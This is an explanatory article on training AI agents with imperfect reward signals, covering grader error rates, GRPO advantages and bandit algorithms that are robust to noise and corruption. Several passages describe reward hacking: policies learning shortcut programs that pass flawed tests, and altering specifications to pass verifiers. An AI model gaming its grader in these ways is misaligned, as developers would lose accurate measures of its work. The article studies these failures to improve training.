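# Exploration and Reward Noise in Training AI Agents from Imperfect Feedback

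## How a reward signal trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, without showing it the correct action. The system tries something and receives a score, and a training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has a long history in games and robotics, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) calls it central to building language models that reason well.

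Every method of scoring an agent's work makes mistakes. For example, a test suite may miss a bug, or a human rater may prefer the worse of two answers. Some mistakes only mean that the agent needs more attempts, and so more time or data, to reach the same skill. Others change what it learns. Telling them apart requires knowing how training uses scores to update the model.

### Policy, rollout, grader

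A language model that writes code might be asked for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which here means a probability distribution over everything it might write in reply, so two replies to the same task will usually differ. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, which could be a single reply containing the median function or, for an agent that repairs a bug in a large codebase, a long series of file edits and commands that ends when the agent submits its patch. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim of the whole field as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

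The *grader* turns a rollout into a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example for code. This grader writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they all pass within three seconds and 0.0 otherwise. The training algorithm receives no other information about the program.

Suppose the tests for the median contain only lists of odd length. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes them all but is wrong on most lists of even length. Its *graded reward*, the score the grader gives, is 1. Its *true reward*, the score it would get if the grader measured the designer's intention without error, is 0. Accepting this program is a false positive. The opposite mistake, a false negative, happens when a busy machine delays a correct program past the three-second limit and the grader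 rejects it.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) starts from the observation that a model can pass its tests and still be wrong on inputs they do not cover. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy rewards in Python programming, uses z for whether the program is really correct and r for the reward the checker gives, which is what training uses. Gupta and Joshi point out that even z depends on a decision by the designer. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer cares about sound reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

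### Options of unknown value

Scores can mislead a learner even when the grader is perfect. The simplest case, which needs no language model, is the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several options with unknown average payoffs, and in each round picks one and sees only its payoff. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces the problem to a 1952 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins and names clinical trials and online advertising as typical uses. A doctor who gives every patient the treatment that looks best so far learns nothing more about the others.

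The usual measure of failure is *regret*: the expected payoff of always choosing the best option, minus the expected payoff of the options that the player actually chose. Over T rounds this is

R = T·μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T),

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μ_t that of the option chosen in round t.

Suppose a coding agent can choose between two habits. Writing the program immediately passes the tests 40% of the time, and trying a few examples before submitting passes 70% of the time. The agent doesn't know these rates, so it tries each habit once and from then on uses whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, the better habit fails on its only trial and the worse one succeeds, even though the grader makes no errors. The recorded averages are then 0 and 1. The worse habit's average will fall towards 0.4 but can never reach 0, so the agent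 never tries the better habit again. It misses an expected 0.3 passes on each further task, so its regret after 1,000 tasks is about 300.

This failure shows up as regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes as the standard weakness of purely greedy choice. Good algorithms keep the growth logarithmic through *exploration*, which means spending some rounds on options whose value is still uncertain. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats picking an option at random in a small fixed share of rounds as the simplest remedy. These random picks keep adding regret, so Murphy suggests shrinking their share over time. Greedy choice isn't always bad, though. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* finds that it produces a good deal of exploration by itself when there are many options.

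Regret is always relative to a particular reward. If the tests overrate one of the habits, an agent can bring its regret in graded reward close to zero while still accumulating regret in true reward.

### From scores to a changed policy

Murphy treats training a language model on single replies as a contextual bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the whole reply is one action, and the episode ends once the reply is scored. There are far too many possible replies to store an average score for each, so the algorithm adjusts the policy directly.

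*Policy-gradient* methods sample rollouts and use calculus to find the direction to shift the model's parameters that would make each rollout more probable. They then move the parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on the rollout's score. Averaged over many samples, these moves point in a direction that increases expected graded reward.

Individual updates are very noisy. A standard improvement is to subtract a baseline, roughly the score expected on the task, from each rollout's reward. The difference is called the *advantage*. Training then makes rollouts more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates. The probabilities of all replies must sum to one, so the effects of adding a constant to every reward cancel out on average.

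PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), for years the usual algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. For a language model, that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which needs less computation because it replaces the second network with a comparison of several attempts at the same task.

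1. For each prompt, sample a group of G rollouts from the current policy.
2. Run the grader on each, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Compute the advantage of each rollout: A = (r − mean) / std, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.
4. Raise the probability of the rollouts with positive A, lower that of the rollouts with negative A, and start again with the updated policy.

A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update. An optional KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question on about 144,000 mathematics questions and graded them with a learned reward model. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Rate or Fate?*, which is closer to the coding example, used unit tests on 10,239 Python problems, with 8 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

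Say the model writes four median programs and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation (the population version, which divides by four) is about 0.433. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing program gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The other possible groups of four work out like this:

| Graded rewards | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
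|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| all equal | 0 | 0 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

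The table also shows how a single grading error affects training. Suppose the first program is correct and the second is the one that fails on even-length lists. If the tests accept both, the group moves from the top row to the row below it. The faulty program's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.00, so training makes it more likely. The correct program's advantage drops from 1.73 to 1.00, although its score was right. If instead the grader times out on the one correct program, all four rewards are 0 and training does not reinforce that program.

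Whenever all rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Such groups are common even with a correct grader. If the policy solves a task 10% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group fail 43% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail 92% of the time, and even 64 rollouts all fail slightly more than half the time. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters these groups out.

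GRPO faces a different form of the exploration problem because it has no separate mechanism for trying uncertain options and explores only by sampling from the policy. A solution that the policy almost never writes almost never gets a score, and in the meantime the updates make the solutions that did score well more likely.

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a faulty line of code and the harmless import statement above it are rewarded or penalized equally. Murphy calls the approach statistically inefficient for this reason. The problem matters more for agents that take many steps, where a single score at the end is applied to the whole sequence of actions.

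### Where the scores come from, and where they act

Unit tests are one of several kinds of grader. For mathematics, an answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, and it must treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. Training on automatic checks of an answer or a program is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The term comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and Gupta and Joshi credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. *CodeMidas* (2026) applies it to coding agents, running GRPO on the results of synthesised tests without a learned grader.

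A formal verifier is stricter than a test suite because it checks whether a program meets a written specification on all inputs. An agent could still pass by altering the specification or assuming what it was supposed to prove, so the training environment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* includes an audit that rejects any program that does either.

Many tasks have no such check, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades the response. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is a weighted combination of these verdicts. Some weights are negative to penalise unwanted behaviour. The remaining common source of rewards is a reward model, which developers usually train on human comparisons of responses.

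Scores from any source affect the finished agent in two ways. First, training uses each reward to compute an advantage, then uses the advantage to update the parameters. Second, scores help developers choose which version of the model to keep. Developers save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*. Because the last checkpoint is not always the best, they commonly compare checkpoints by their scores on held-out tasks, which a grader may also assign.

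A rising reward may not mean that an agent is getting better at its intended task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports training and validation reward at each checkpoint of a run that made roughly 200,000 calls to a program verifier. The model quickly learned to raise its reward, but the reward gave partial credit to programs that built without passing verification. The paper therefore presents the increase as progress on the verifier pipeline, which may or may not be progress on the original tasks.

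The grader that provides rewards during training can be different from the one used to compare checkpoints. In the judge experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model assesses programs against unit tests during training, while the validation score comes from actually running the tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also uses a separate "golden" verifier for evaluation, but warns that agreement with it does not prove a response is correct. If a team uses the same flawed test suite for both training and validation, the validation score won't reveal the flaw. For example, if every list in the suite has odd length, training reinforces a median program that fails on even-length lists, and validation gives a perfect score to the checkpoint that writes it most reliably.

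## Kinds of reward error and how common they are

### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

For a grader that only passes or fails rollouts, the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a right one. *Youden's J* combines them:

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR.

The term in brackets is the share of right rollouts that pass, so J measures how much more often right rollouts pass than wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flips a coin or accepts everything. A negative J means wrong rollouts pass more often than right ones.

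Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the average score that such a grader gives. Let "true" be 1 for a right rollout and 0 for a wrong one. A right rollout passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so

E[graded | true] = (1 − FNR) × true + FPR × (1 − true)

= FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × true

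= FPR + J × true.

The paper's main synthetic experiments use an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, so J is 0.7. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8, and wrong answers receive 0.1. Subtracting a baseline during training removes the constant FPR, leaving a gap of 0.7 between correct and wrong answers, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. In theory, a smaller gap slows learning but doesn't change its direction, as long as J stays above zero.

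The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same for every task and every response. It also assumes that, among equally correct rollouts, the grader's mistakes do not depend on what the policy wrote. Cai and colleagues show that if the second assumption fails, the expected update gains a covariance term. This term is large when the wrong rollouts that pass share a feature that training can make more likely, such as a stock phrase.

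### What the two rates leave out

"Noise" often means errors that average out. If a judge marking essays out of ten is a point too generous as often as it is a point too harsh, its noise has zero mean, and the average of many gradings approaches the right mark. Pass-or-fail errors don't average out, because a wrong program's score can only be too high and a right program's only too low. If a grader with an FPR of 0.1 scores the same wrong program repeatedly, with independent errors, the average approaches 0.1 instead of 0. Random pass-or-fail errors therefore bias the score of every rollout, but they do little harm to the ranking because the bias is the same for all wrong rollouts and the same for all right ones.

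The tests that contain only lists of odd length are a harder case. The program that returns the middle element passes them every time, so there is no variance and this isn't noise in the everyday sense. The score is still off by 1, the largest possible error, because making a grader deterministic removes its variance but not its bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of training on automatic checks, since a deterministic program computes the reward. It allows one exception, for solutions that pass the check without being correct, but that exception covers every false positive.

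Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, instead distinguish random from systematic error. An error is random if, given whether the rollout is right, it is independent of both the task and the response, and systematic if it depends on either. The odd-length tests make a systematic error, since whether a wrong program passes depends on what is wrong with it. Timeouts on a busy machine are also partly systematic, even though nobody can predict which run they will spoil, because slow programs hit the time limit more often than fast ones. A policy can therefore reduce this error by writing faster code.

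One of the stress tests by Cai and colleagues mixes the two in the opposite way. The grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in risky formats, such as decimals. A hash of the task and the response determines which answers it rejects. Although this makes each verdict deterministic, a policy could not realistically learn to predict the hash, though it could learn to avoid decimals.

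Reward errors also differ in whether grading a rollout again can correct them. Rerunning the tests on a quieter machine may correct a timeout, but a wrong answer key produces the same error every time. Suppose the key for a problem says 14 and the correct answer is 12. Every correct rollout fails, and only rollouts that answer 14 pass, so J for this task is zero or negative. If 10% of the keys in a dataset are wrong, the checker is otherwise perfect and correct rollouts are spread evenly over the tasks, J for the whole dataset is still about 0.9, even though the score is uninformative or misleading on a tenth of the tasks.

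Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, consider wrong answer keys a more persistent problem than faulty checkers, which engineers can often fix. They rechecked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They also examined a set of deliberately wrong labels that earlier researchers had used to study noise, and excluded 16.4% of it because the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some of these problems had several valid answers but a key that listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

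GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so it also matters whether the errors in a group are independent. If a grader with an FNR of 25% scores a group of four correct programs and errs independently on each, the group gets mixed scores 68% of the time, and training then makes the rejected programs less likely even though they are correct. If the errors are instead shared, because all four programs print their output in the same format and the tests either accept or reject it, the scores are all equal and every advantage is zero. Shared errors do less damage here, but sampling more rollouts doesn't average them out.

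Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group. The data were 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, gave to mathematics problems. At that correlation, eight answers carry about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones, by a standard formula from survey sampling, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may come from the problems and not the checker, since a problem that the model never solves can't produce a false negative. Xin does not try to separate the two causes.

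Unlike pass-or-fail errors, errors on an open-ended scale can be larger than 1. For example, an agent might be rewarded for how much it speeds up a program, based on imprecise timing. If the timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of 1,000 is usually a little over 0.3. Normal distributions have light tails, meaning that large errors become rare very quickly, while in heavy-tailed distributions they become rare more slowly. If the probability of an error above x is (0.1/x)², the largest of 1,000 exceeds 3 about two times in three. The program with the highest score is then quite likely to be the one with the largest timing error. GRPO limits the effect of one enormous score, because that score's advantage in a group of eight can't exceed about 2.65. However, dividing by the standard deviation also shrinks the differences between the other seven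 almost to nothing.

### Two graders with the same error rate

Suppose a policy writes programs to compute the median of a list. Half are correct, 10% take the shortcut of always returning the middle element of the sorted list, and 40% have other faults, such as not sorting the list. Grader A accepts every correct program and each wrong one with probability 0.2, whatever its fault. Grader B is the test suite that contains only odd-length lists.

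| Program | Share of rollouts | Average score from A | Average score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Middle-element shortcut | 10% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Other faults | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |

Both graders are wrong on 10% of rollouts. Both have an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 0 and a J of 0.8.

With grader A, all wrong programs get the same score on average, so the policy can raise its expected score only by being correct more often. With grader B, the policy can learn to sort the list, but it can't learn from the score that a list of even length needs the average of its two middle elements, because the shortcut scores as high as the correct program. If training removes the other faults and leaves five correct programs for every shortcut, every rollout passes and learning stops, although one in six is still wrong. If the policy then drifts towards the shortcut, which is easier to write,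 the graded reward stays at 1.

Systematic false negatives have a different effect. If the tests rejected correct programs that contain comments, the policy could recover its reward by leaving the comments out, and it would still be able to compute a median.

A higher error rate doesn't reliably indicate a worse grader. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that one pattern of false positives made performance collapse. A symmetric version of that pattern accepted strictly more wrong answers but only stopped the model from improving further.

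### Rates in real graders

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a real checker with an error much like grader B's. It compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, so it rejects 501 when the reference answer is 500 but accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. Its FPR on off-by-one answers averaged 16% over the test set, but was 0% for reference answers below 10,000 and 100% for those from 10,000 upwards.

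Published error figures are hard to compare because they are percentages of different things:

| Grader | Finding | Percentage of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% right but rejected, 0% wrong but accepted | all 500 answers | Cai and colleagues |
| Judge model on MATH-500 | 16.2% right but rejected, 33.6% wrong but accepted | all 500 answers | Cai and colleagues |
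| Four configurations of mathematics checkers | 53.8% to 95.2% accepted | equivalent rewrites of reference answers | Xin |
| Rule checker on mathematics | 38.5% were right | 226,000 rejected responses | Gupta and Joshi |
| Tests in SWE-bench Verified | 28.5% accept a patch known to be wrong | sampled tasks | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% rejected; 2.0% accepted | right responses; wrong responses | Gupta and Joshi |

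Only the last row gives both an FNR and an FPR as defined above. The definitions make a large difference for the judge model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of grading errors, report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for it without saying what these are percentages of. Read as an FPR and an FNR, these figures would give a J of 0.50, which would make the judge a usable grader. But the appendix by Cai and colleagues counts 168 false positives and 81 false negatives among 500 answers, so the judge was wrong on 249 of them, or about half. If half the answers were right (the paper puts the untrained model's accuracy at 52%), the FPR was 67%, the FNR 32% and J almost exactly 0. No other split between right and wrong answers would raise J above 0.04. With half the answers right, the rule checker's 52 false negatives would give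 an FNR of 21% and a J of 0.79.

The same caution applies to the 38.5% figure, which is the share of rejected responses that were correct. Papers sometimes cite it as a false-negative rate (FNR), but for a checker that accepts half of all responses and makes no false positives, it corresponds to an FNR of 28%.

Rule checkers for mathematics produce few false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, and that the checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the share of correct answers accepted falls to between 35% and 58%. Many of the false negatives are trivial. In one case that Cai and colleagues reproduce, the checker rejected 0.028672 because the same number was written in the answer key as 448/15625.

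For the audit in the table, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection is an error. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures in one configuration. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Another checker was correct whenever it returned a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of its inputs. If a training run scores those inputs as 0, they become false negatives.

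These rates are for rewrites, and models don't write every variant equally often. The study of rollout groups used real model outputs and found far less disagreement. It compared a different set of four rule-based configurations, and switching between them changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The choice of configuration therefore probably matters less in training than the range from 53.8% to 95.2% suggests, at least for a model whose answers are mostly in a standard format.

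Test suites for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger suite had errors too. For SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug reports from real software projects, an attacker searched for wrong patches that pass the tests and found one in 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure the share of tasks that an attacker can exploit. A policy that isn't searching for such patches may rarely produce them, so its FPR could be much lower. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

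Judge models mostly err by accepting incorrect responses. The judge on MATH-500 passed a response that had restated the problem incorrectly and then printed a long string of empty answer boxes. Gupta and Joshi also report tests in which the response was just a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought process:". The average false positive rate on these ranged from 6% to 80.6% across judges, and larger judges didn't reliably have lower rates. Most of the AceMath reward model's errors, however, are rejections. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

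Some graders make few errors. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model proposes counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a separate program for each theorem checks them. Because a language model wrote these programs, one of the researchers independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs, 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. The audit traced no case to a faulty program, though with 177 cases the error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

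### Why measured rates go out of date

Even when FPR and FNR stay constant, the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong falls as the policy improves. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, 53% of accepted rollouts are wrong if the policy succeeds 10% of the time, and 3% are wrong if it succeeds 80% of the time.

Systematic errors make the rates themselves move. The FPR is an average over the wrong rollouts that the policy currently produces:

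FPR = Σ (share of wrong rollouts with fault k) × (probability that the grader accepts fault k).

Training changes the policy, and with it the share of each fault, but the grader's probability of accepting each fault stays the same. Grader A accepts every fault equally often, so its FPR stays at 20% whatever the shares are. With grader B, the FPR rises from 20% to 100% once the shortcut is the only fault left, and J falls from 0.8 to 0, even though the test suite hasn't changed.

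Egashira and colleagues observed this in training. They used arithmetic problems, which can be graded perfectly, and modified the grader to also accept wrong answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one. The modified grader's false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

False-negative rates can rise or fall. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose checker rejected right answers in English. The policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the false negatives disappeared. Xin cites evidence that rule checkers reject more right answers from stronger models, whose correct answers come in more varied formats. Gupta and Joshi also report that a grader working without a reference answer rejected a smaller share of wrong responses when they came from stronger models, falling from 68% to 17%. This comparison was between different models, not stages of one model's training.

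Error rates don't always drift, though. In an 800-step run on the leaky MBPP tests, false positives inflated the training reward but did not become more common. Gupta and Joshi consider drift mostly a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer, because few studies have measured error rates during training. They recommend estimating both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

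## Upper confidence bounds when rewards are noisy, corrupted or biased

A greedy agent can give up the better of two options after one unlucky trial, because it ignores how many scores each average is based on. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms add a margin to each average, wide when the agent has few scores for that option and narrow when it has many, and choose the option with the highest total. The agent thus acts as if each option were as good as its scores plausibly allow, a principle called *optimism under uncertainty*. Trying an option either benefits the agent, if the option is good, or produces new scores that lower its total.

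The performance guarantee for these algorithms has a short proof, so we can see which step each kind of scoring error invalidates.

### The UCB1 rule

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If n independent rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ, then for any a > 0

P(average ≥ μ + a) ≤ exp(−2na²),

and the same limit holds for an average below μ − a. Suppose the agent has completed t rounds and wants the probability of such an error to be at most 1/t⁴. Setting exp(−2na²) equal to 1/t⁴ gives a = √(2 ln t / n). The UCB1 rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced, tries every option once and from then on chooses the one with the largest

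average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has used, or "pulled", that option.

In the coding agent example, the better habit failed on its only trial while the worse one succeeded. The better habit's average is 0, but its margin is √(2 ln t), which keeps growing while the habit goes untried. Even if the worse habit succeeds every time, the better one has the higher total after six tasks (1.89 against 1.85), so the agent returns to it on the seventh.

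To bound the regret, let Δ be the gap between the mean of the best option and that of a worse one. UCB1 can choose the worse option only if the best option's average is at least a full margin too low, the worse option's average is at least a full margin too high, or the worse option's margin is still more than Δ/2. The first two events are so unlikely that, summed over all rounds, they add only a constant. The third becomes impossible once the agent has pulled the option 8 ln t / Δ² times. Over T rounds, the expected number of pulls of the worse option is therefore at most

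8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret. For the two habits, with pass rates of 70% and 40%, UCB1's regret over a million tasks is at most about 370, while the greedy agent's 12% chance of getting stuck adds an expected 36,000 to its regret. Over 1,000 tasks, UCB1's bound is about 185, which is higher than the expected 36 from the greedy agent getting stuck, so the guarantee is not very informative for short runs.

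Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in regret on every problem, although the factor of 8 in UCB1's bound could be improved. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, Auer and colleagues found that choosing at random in a shrinking share of rounds nearly always performed best if they tuned the rate of shrinkage to the problem, but its performance deteriorated rapidly if they didn't. A version of UCB1 that also estimates each option's variance performed almost as well without such tuning.

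*Thompson sampling* explores by chance instead of by adding a margin. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the option with the highest draw. It therefore uses each option with the probability, given the scores so far, that the option is the best. Suppose the agent starts from uniform distributions, then the better habit fails once and the other succeeds once. The agent still has a one-in-six chance of using the better habit on the next task.

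The UCB1 bound has three premises:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Similar rules work for unbounded rewards if their tails are light enough.
- An option's rewards are independent, with a constant mean. Auer and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough: whatever the option's earlier rewards were, the expected value of the next one must equal its mean.
- That mean is the option's true value. The proof doesn't use this premise, but without it the bound applies only to graded reward.

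### Random flips

Suppose two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and the grader reverses each verdict with probability 0.2, regardless of the option. The first option passes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the second with probability 0.50. The better option still passes more often, but the gap, Δ, shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The bound on pulls of the worse option is proportional to 1/Δ², so it grows by a factor of (0.10/0.06)², or about 2.8. Over a million rounds, it rises from about 11,000 to about 31,000, which is still only 3% of the rounds.

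The extra factor is 1/J², where J is Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, proved regret bounds with this factor for versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. They had in mind flips that users of a recommender system could add deliberately to hide their individual answers. They also derived a lower bound for any algorithm with low regret on all problems of this kind. With the numbers above, the lower bound also rises by a factor of 2.8, so a better way of choosing options can't avoid the extra regret.

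UCB1 doesn't need the flip rate as input if it is the same for every option. If the rates differ, the ranking can change. Suppose the grader rejects 30% of correct outputs from the first option and makes no other mistakes. The first option's score then drops from 0.6 to 0.42, below the second's 0.50, and UCB1 settles on the second. The algorithms of Gajane and colleagues can handle different rates for different options, but they need those rates as input to convert 0.42 back to 0.6.

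### Rare, very large errors

Suppose the reward is a program's speedup over a baseline. Fourteen measurements give 1.2, and one gives 31.2 because the baseline run stalled. The average is 3.2, so this program looks far better than one that really doubles the speed.

Such outliers violate the first premise. When rewards are light-tailed, the margin needed around an average grows very slowly as the agent demands more certainty. If we know only that the variance is finite, the standard guarantee (Chebyshev's inequality) needs a margin about 23 times wider than light-tailed rewards do for an error probability of one in 10,000. UCB would then spend far more rounds on bad options.

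*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) keeps the UCB rule but replaces the average with an estimate that is less sensitive to extreme rewards. One such estimate is the *median of means*. The agent splits an option's rewards into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. With five blocks of three measurements, the stalled run raises one block's average to 11.2. The other four average 1.2, so the median is 1.2. Another is a truncated mean, which drops rewards above a threshold that rises as data accumulate.

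With these estimators, finite variance is enough for regret of order ln T / Δ, the same order as for bounded rewards. If the variance is infinite, regret can still be logarithmic in T, but small gaps add more regret. When the rewards have finite moments only up to order 1 + ε, with ε below 1, the factor 1/Δ becomes 1/Δ^(1/ε). The timing errors described earlier, which exceed x with probability (0.1/x)², are a borderline case. Their variance is infinite, but all their moments of order below 2 are finite, so ε can be arbitrarily close to 1.

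The higher regret is unavoidable because some large rewards are real. Bubeck and colleagues prove this with options that usually pay nothing. For ε = 1 and a gap of 0.1, one option pays 5 with probability 4% and the other pays 5 with probability 2%. For ε = 0.5, the payoff is 25 and the probabilities are 0.8% and 0.4%. The gap is the same, but the payoffs that reveal it are five times rarer. An agent that dismissed every large payoff as an error would see no difference between the options.

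These methods assume that an option's mean is right, even when individual scores vary wildly. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) points out that the parameters chosen in 2012 for heavy tails leave the estimators vulnerable to corrupted data. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and Basu (2023) study the case where a fixed share of rewards, less than half, comes from an arbitrary distribution instead of the option's own. Their algorithm achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run when rewards are normally distributed with known variance. But it can't always tell which option is better, because corrupting 5% of the scores can make two normal distributions look identical when their means are less than about 0.13 standard deviations apart.

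### A limited amount of corruption

The second premise fails if something interferes with the scores in only some rounds. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it so that an algorithm stops showing it. In the paper's model, an adversary who knows all past choices can change the rewards before the agent sees the reward for its choice. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option's reward, and C is the total over all rounds.

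A small C can greatly increase UCB1's regret. Suppose two options have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the adversary turns every reward from the better option into 0. UCB1 then returns to that option only when its margin alone exceeds the other option's mean plus margin, which is a little over 0.5. This happens about 2 ln T / 0.5² times, or roughly 110 times in a million rounds. About 44 of those attempts would have failed anyway, so about 66 false rejections cause almost 100,000 in regret. The adversary can place them efficiently because UCB1 is deterministic and its next choice is therefore predictable.

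A related method, *active arm elimination*, is even more fragile. It tries the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse, so an adversary who corrupts only the early rounds can remove the best option for good. Lykouris and colleagues make it robust by running several copies side by side, giving slower copies a smaller share of the rounds. A copy that gets 1% of the rounds receives on average 1% of the corruption, so a total of 100 shrinks to about 1. When a slow copy drops an option, the faster ones drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know C, and up to logarithmic factors, its regret for K options is of order K·C times its regret on clean data. Any algorithm that keeps logarithmic regret on clean data must have regret that grows in proportion to C.

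Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the multiplication with an addition. Their bound is of order K·C plus the usual sum of 1/Δ terms, again up to logarithms. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the part of the bound that depends on corruption falls from 2,000 to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in epochs that get longer and longer:

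1. Estimate each option's gap from the previous epoch alone.
2. In the new epoch, pull each option a number of times proportional to 1/gap², so that options that look bad get few pulls but always some.
3. Discard the old estimates and repeat.

Because the algorithm discards old scores and never drops an option, early corruption eventually loses its influence. The constants are large, however. With two options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the first epoch alone takes about 21,000 pulls. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) reviews later work that extended the corruption model to other bandit problems, including ones in which the agent compares options in pairs.

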